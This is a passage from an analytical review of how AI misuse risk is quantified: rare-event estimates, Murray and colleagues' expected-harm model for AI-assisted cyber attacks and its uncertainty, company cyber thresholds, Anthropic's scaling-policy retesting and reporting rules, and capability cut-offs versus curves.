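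Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases to accurately predict the worst case among the other 70%. But this test was easy, because the random split put paraphrases of nearly every request in both groups, and the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first. Jones and colleagues attempted a much harder extrapolation. Combining the two methods is the obvious next step, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) likewise suggests using better estimates of single queries as inputs to Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

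The method needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason at length. The method also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful. If the judge wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000, evaluators can't distinguish a model whose true rate of harmful answers is zero from one whose true rate is 1 in 10,000, however many samples they take.

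### From harmful answers to dollars

Most people who get a harmful answer will do nothing with it, so a count of harmful answers does not measure harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives an illustrative calculation of expected annual liability from a benchmark failure rate, about three million queries a year, the prevalence of the problem, the chance of legal enforcement and the size of the damages. The paper uses the calculation to expose the assumptions involved and does not claim that there is a universal way to convert benchmark scores into harm.

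Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made the most detailed attempt so far for cyber attacks. They modelled nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each one, the expected harm per year is

$$H = N \times F \times P \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $F$ the number of attacks each makes in a year, $P$ the chance that an attack succeeds and $D$ the damage from a success. In their example of ransomware attacks on small businesses without AI, 10 criminal groups each make 200 attacks a year, 6.4% succeed, and a success costs about $0.8 million. The expected harm is about $102 million a year.

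To estimate $P$, the researchers divide an attack into steps, such as getting into the network, gaining administrator rights and moving to other machines. They take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' tactics. Experts estimate the chance of each step given success at the previous one, and the model multiplies the estimates. Like Google DeepMind's milestone method, this method can miss attackers who succeed by another route. Multiplying also compounds errors, so an expert who rates each of nine steps 10% too high will overestimate $P$ by a factor of 2.4.

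The model represents AI ability with two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, the second of which is a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and ask experts to suppose that attackers have an AI that can solve every task up to a given one. The experts then estimate each factor again, giving a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range. With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, a single scenario requires 50 sets of estimates.

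Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the small-business scenario, discussed their answers and then revised them. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated five experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the scenario that both groups estimated, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human estimates implied a much larger increase in total harm, in some cases more than ten times as large.

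### What is measured and what is judged

| Link in the chain | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|
| Which benchmark tasks a model solves | Measured |
| Attackers, attacks and success rates without AI | Incident reports and surveys, with expert judgement to fill the gaps |
| Damage per attack without AI | Surveys of victims, which disagree widely |
| How benchmark ability changes each factor | Judged by nine experts in one scenario and by simulated experts in eight |
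| How defenders respond | Left out |

The harm estimate depends mostly on the fourth link, but no data yet connect a Cybench score to the number of criminal groups or the size of a ransom. The benchmark is also only loosely relevant to some steps. Murray and colleagues use Cybench for ransom negotiations because its cryptography tasks give some indication of how well an attacker can encrypt files, and they acknowledge that it is a poor fit.

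Some of the results are clearly artefacts. In two of the nine scenarios, the model implies that AI available in late 2025 made attackers less harmful. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable tools would slow skilled attackers down. They also gave much narrower ranges than the baseline did, which removed the high values that raise an average.

The researchers defend using expert judgement by arguing that trials have limits too. Nobody can run a realistic trial of state hackers attacking espionage targets, and trials of people working with a model can't directly measure the effects of models that don't exist yet. This is a good reason to use experts where measurement is impossible, but evaluators can use simulated networks to measure how often an agent completes several of the steps. They could use those rates instead of asking experts to infer them from a different benchmark.

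Murray and colleagues define ability as the hardest task an AI solves in a single attempt. This measure depends on the token budget, so their model can give different estimates of harm for the same AI.

### How the uncertainty accumulates

The researchers fit a distribution to each estimate and draw 100,000 random combinations. For each combination, they take every factor from the same expert, so an optimist's estimates are combined only with each other. The table gives the simulated experts' results for small-business ransomware, assuming attackers have the best AI available in October 2025.

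| Factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 3.7 | 12 | 58 | 16 |
| Attacks per group per year | 71 | 215 | 588 | 8 |
| Chance of success | 0.4% | 1.6% | 15% | 34 |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.28m | $0.70m | $1.84m | 7 |
| Total harm per year | $8.8m | $103m | $1.75bn | 199 |

Multiplying the four separate ranges would give a factor of about 29,000, but that would require every factor to be at its lowest or highest value at once. If the errors are independent and roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the ranges $R_i$ combine as

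$$\ln R = \sqrt{\sum_i (\ln R_i)^2}$$

This gives a factor of 200, almost exactly the simulation's result. The formula also shows that better data on the chance of success would help most. Cutting that range from 34-fold to 5-fold would reduce the range for the total to about 70-fold. Halving the range for recovery costs would barely change the total's range.

The true uncertainty is probably larger, because all the estimates could be wrong in the same direction. If AI helps attackers much more than anyone expects, it will probably raise several factors together, and those errors would not cancel. The simulated experts also disagreed with each other less than the human experts did, which may reflect a lack of variety more than real agreement.

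The range for a future AI that solves every benchmark task is $30 million to $2.9 billion, which overlaps almost completely with the range for the AI of 2025. The most likely value rises from $103 million for the 2025 AI to $196 million for the future one. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. They consider the models useful for comparing risks and for showing experts where they disagree, and the wide ranges support limiting the models to these uses.

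*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) nevertheless argues that thresholds for misuse should be based on expected harm, and it applies the same six-step method. For cyber, it uses incident data and tests on simulated networks, so measurement replaces some of the judgement. For biology, it finds the evidence too limited to support a number, which is consistent with the wide interval from the largest human trial.

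A threshold in dollars would also need a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose a regulator set a limit of $1 billion a year for small-business ransomware. In the table, the most likely value is about a tenth of that limit, and the 95th percentile is well above it. Whether the AI passes depends on which of these values the regulator uses.

### Numbers in company thresholds

Most companies set thresholds on what a model can do, which is easier to test than the harm it might cause. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) collects the few cyber thresholds that contain numbers. These thresholds are based on quite different relations.

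| Company | Number in the framework | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Magic | Attacks cost a tenth as much | Cost per attack |
| Meta | Vulnerabilities that take expert teams a month or more to find | Human working time |
| OpenAI (2023 draft) | Operators more than twice as productive on key tasks | Uplift |
| xAI | Over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Harm from one event |

OpenAI later dropped its number, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* could not establish why. The numbers can't be compared directly, because one model might cut the cost of easy attacks tenfold without finding any vulnerability that would take experts a month, while another might do the reverse.

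Evaluators also need a test budget to apply each number. We can treat Meta's month as 167 working hours. If AISI's trends of July 2026 continued, the 80% horizon would grow from 2 hours to 167 in 14 to 19 months with a budget of 2.5 million tokens, and from 14 hours to 167 in 5 to 6 months with 50 million. These are poor forecasts of when a model will cross Meta's threshold, because AISI's challenges differ from finding flaws in real software and its earlier trend did not hold. But they show that the choice of budget could change the time a company has before the threshold is reached by about a year.

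### Anthropic's move from retesting to reporting

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the capability thresholds. The policy gave this safety margin no number or unit. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical blog post, Anthropic would routinely check whether, since the last full assessment, six months had passed or effective compute (training compute adjusted for better training methods) had grown more than fourfold. If either had happened, it would run a new assessment. The post objected that "routinely" was a weaker commitment than a fixed six-month deadline.

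A retesting rule like this assumes a relation between compute and ability, in which ability changes little before compute has grown fourfold. That is a reasonable guess for average performance, but for abilities that appear suddenly, fourfold is close to the furthest ahead that Snell and colleagues could predict. Better elicitation can also raise ability more than a fourfold increase in compute would, without any new training, and the six-month limit gave some protection against this.

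An Anthropic employee who had helped implement the policy replied to the post that the company's tests had involved significant under-elicitation, but that the distance to the thresholds was large enough to keep the risk of crossing them low. This argument for a margin is sound if the distance is larger than the elicitation gap, but a pass-or-fail result does not measure either of them.

Written reports are central to Anthropic's 2026 policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February, introduced Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. *Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, keeps both and has sections on the reports' timing, contents and external review. A report can include a capability curve, an explanation of the budget behind it and the uncertainty in the margin, but it constrains a company only if someone has decided beforehand which findings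 require action.

### Why rules need a cut-off and evaluators need a curve

A duty to add safeguards or delay a release has to begin at a point everyone can recognize, and a curve doesn't provide one. A company that wants to release an AI model can argue that the slope is uncertain, that the latest result is an outlier or that the margin is still adequate. With ranges as wide as those in the ransomware model, the company could defend almost any decision.

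The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumed that a general-purpose model had "high impact capabilities" if its training had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A simple cut-off like this is appealing because a regulator can apply it using training records, without testing the model. But the same amount of training compute yields more ability as training methods and elicitation improve.

Cut-offs based on ability avoid part of this problem, but they give a model just below the line the same legal status as one far below it. A developer can also stay below the line by testing with a small budget or a weak scaffold. Measurement error matters most near the line, where a few lucky or unlucky attempts can decide the result. Evaluators with a curve can see how close the model is to the line, how fast the gap is closing and whether a larger budget would have changed the result.

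The two approaches are compatible if the rule is binary and evaluators use the curve to set its threshold. The rule should state the success rate, token budget, number of attempts and scaffold, so that results are comparable across models. It should also require action below the dangerous level, to allow for what the test misses and for progress before the next test.

A developer could calculate that level from AISI's figures. The larger budget made the horizon seven times as long, and a horizon that doubles about every 45 days grows fourfold in three months. A developer who tests every three months with the small budget, and wants safeguards ready before models reach Meta's 167 hours, should act when the measured horizon reaches 167 / (7 × 4), or about 6 hours. Both factors are uncertain and will change as models improve, so the developer would have to measure them again for each generation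 and publish them with the result. Testing with the larger budget would remove the factor of seven and let the developer wait until the measured horizon reached about 42 hours, which gives developers a reason to pay for better tests.
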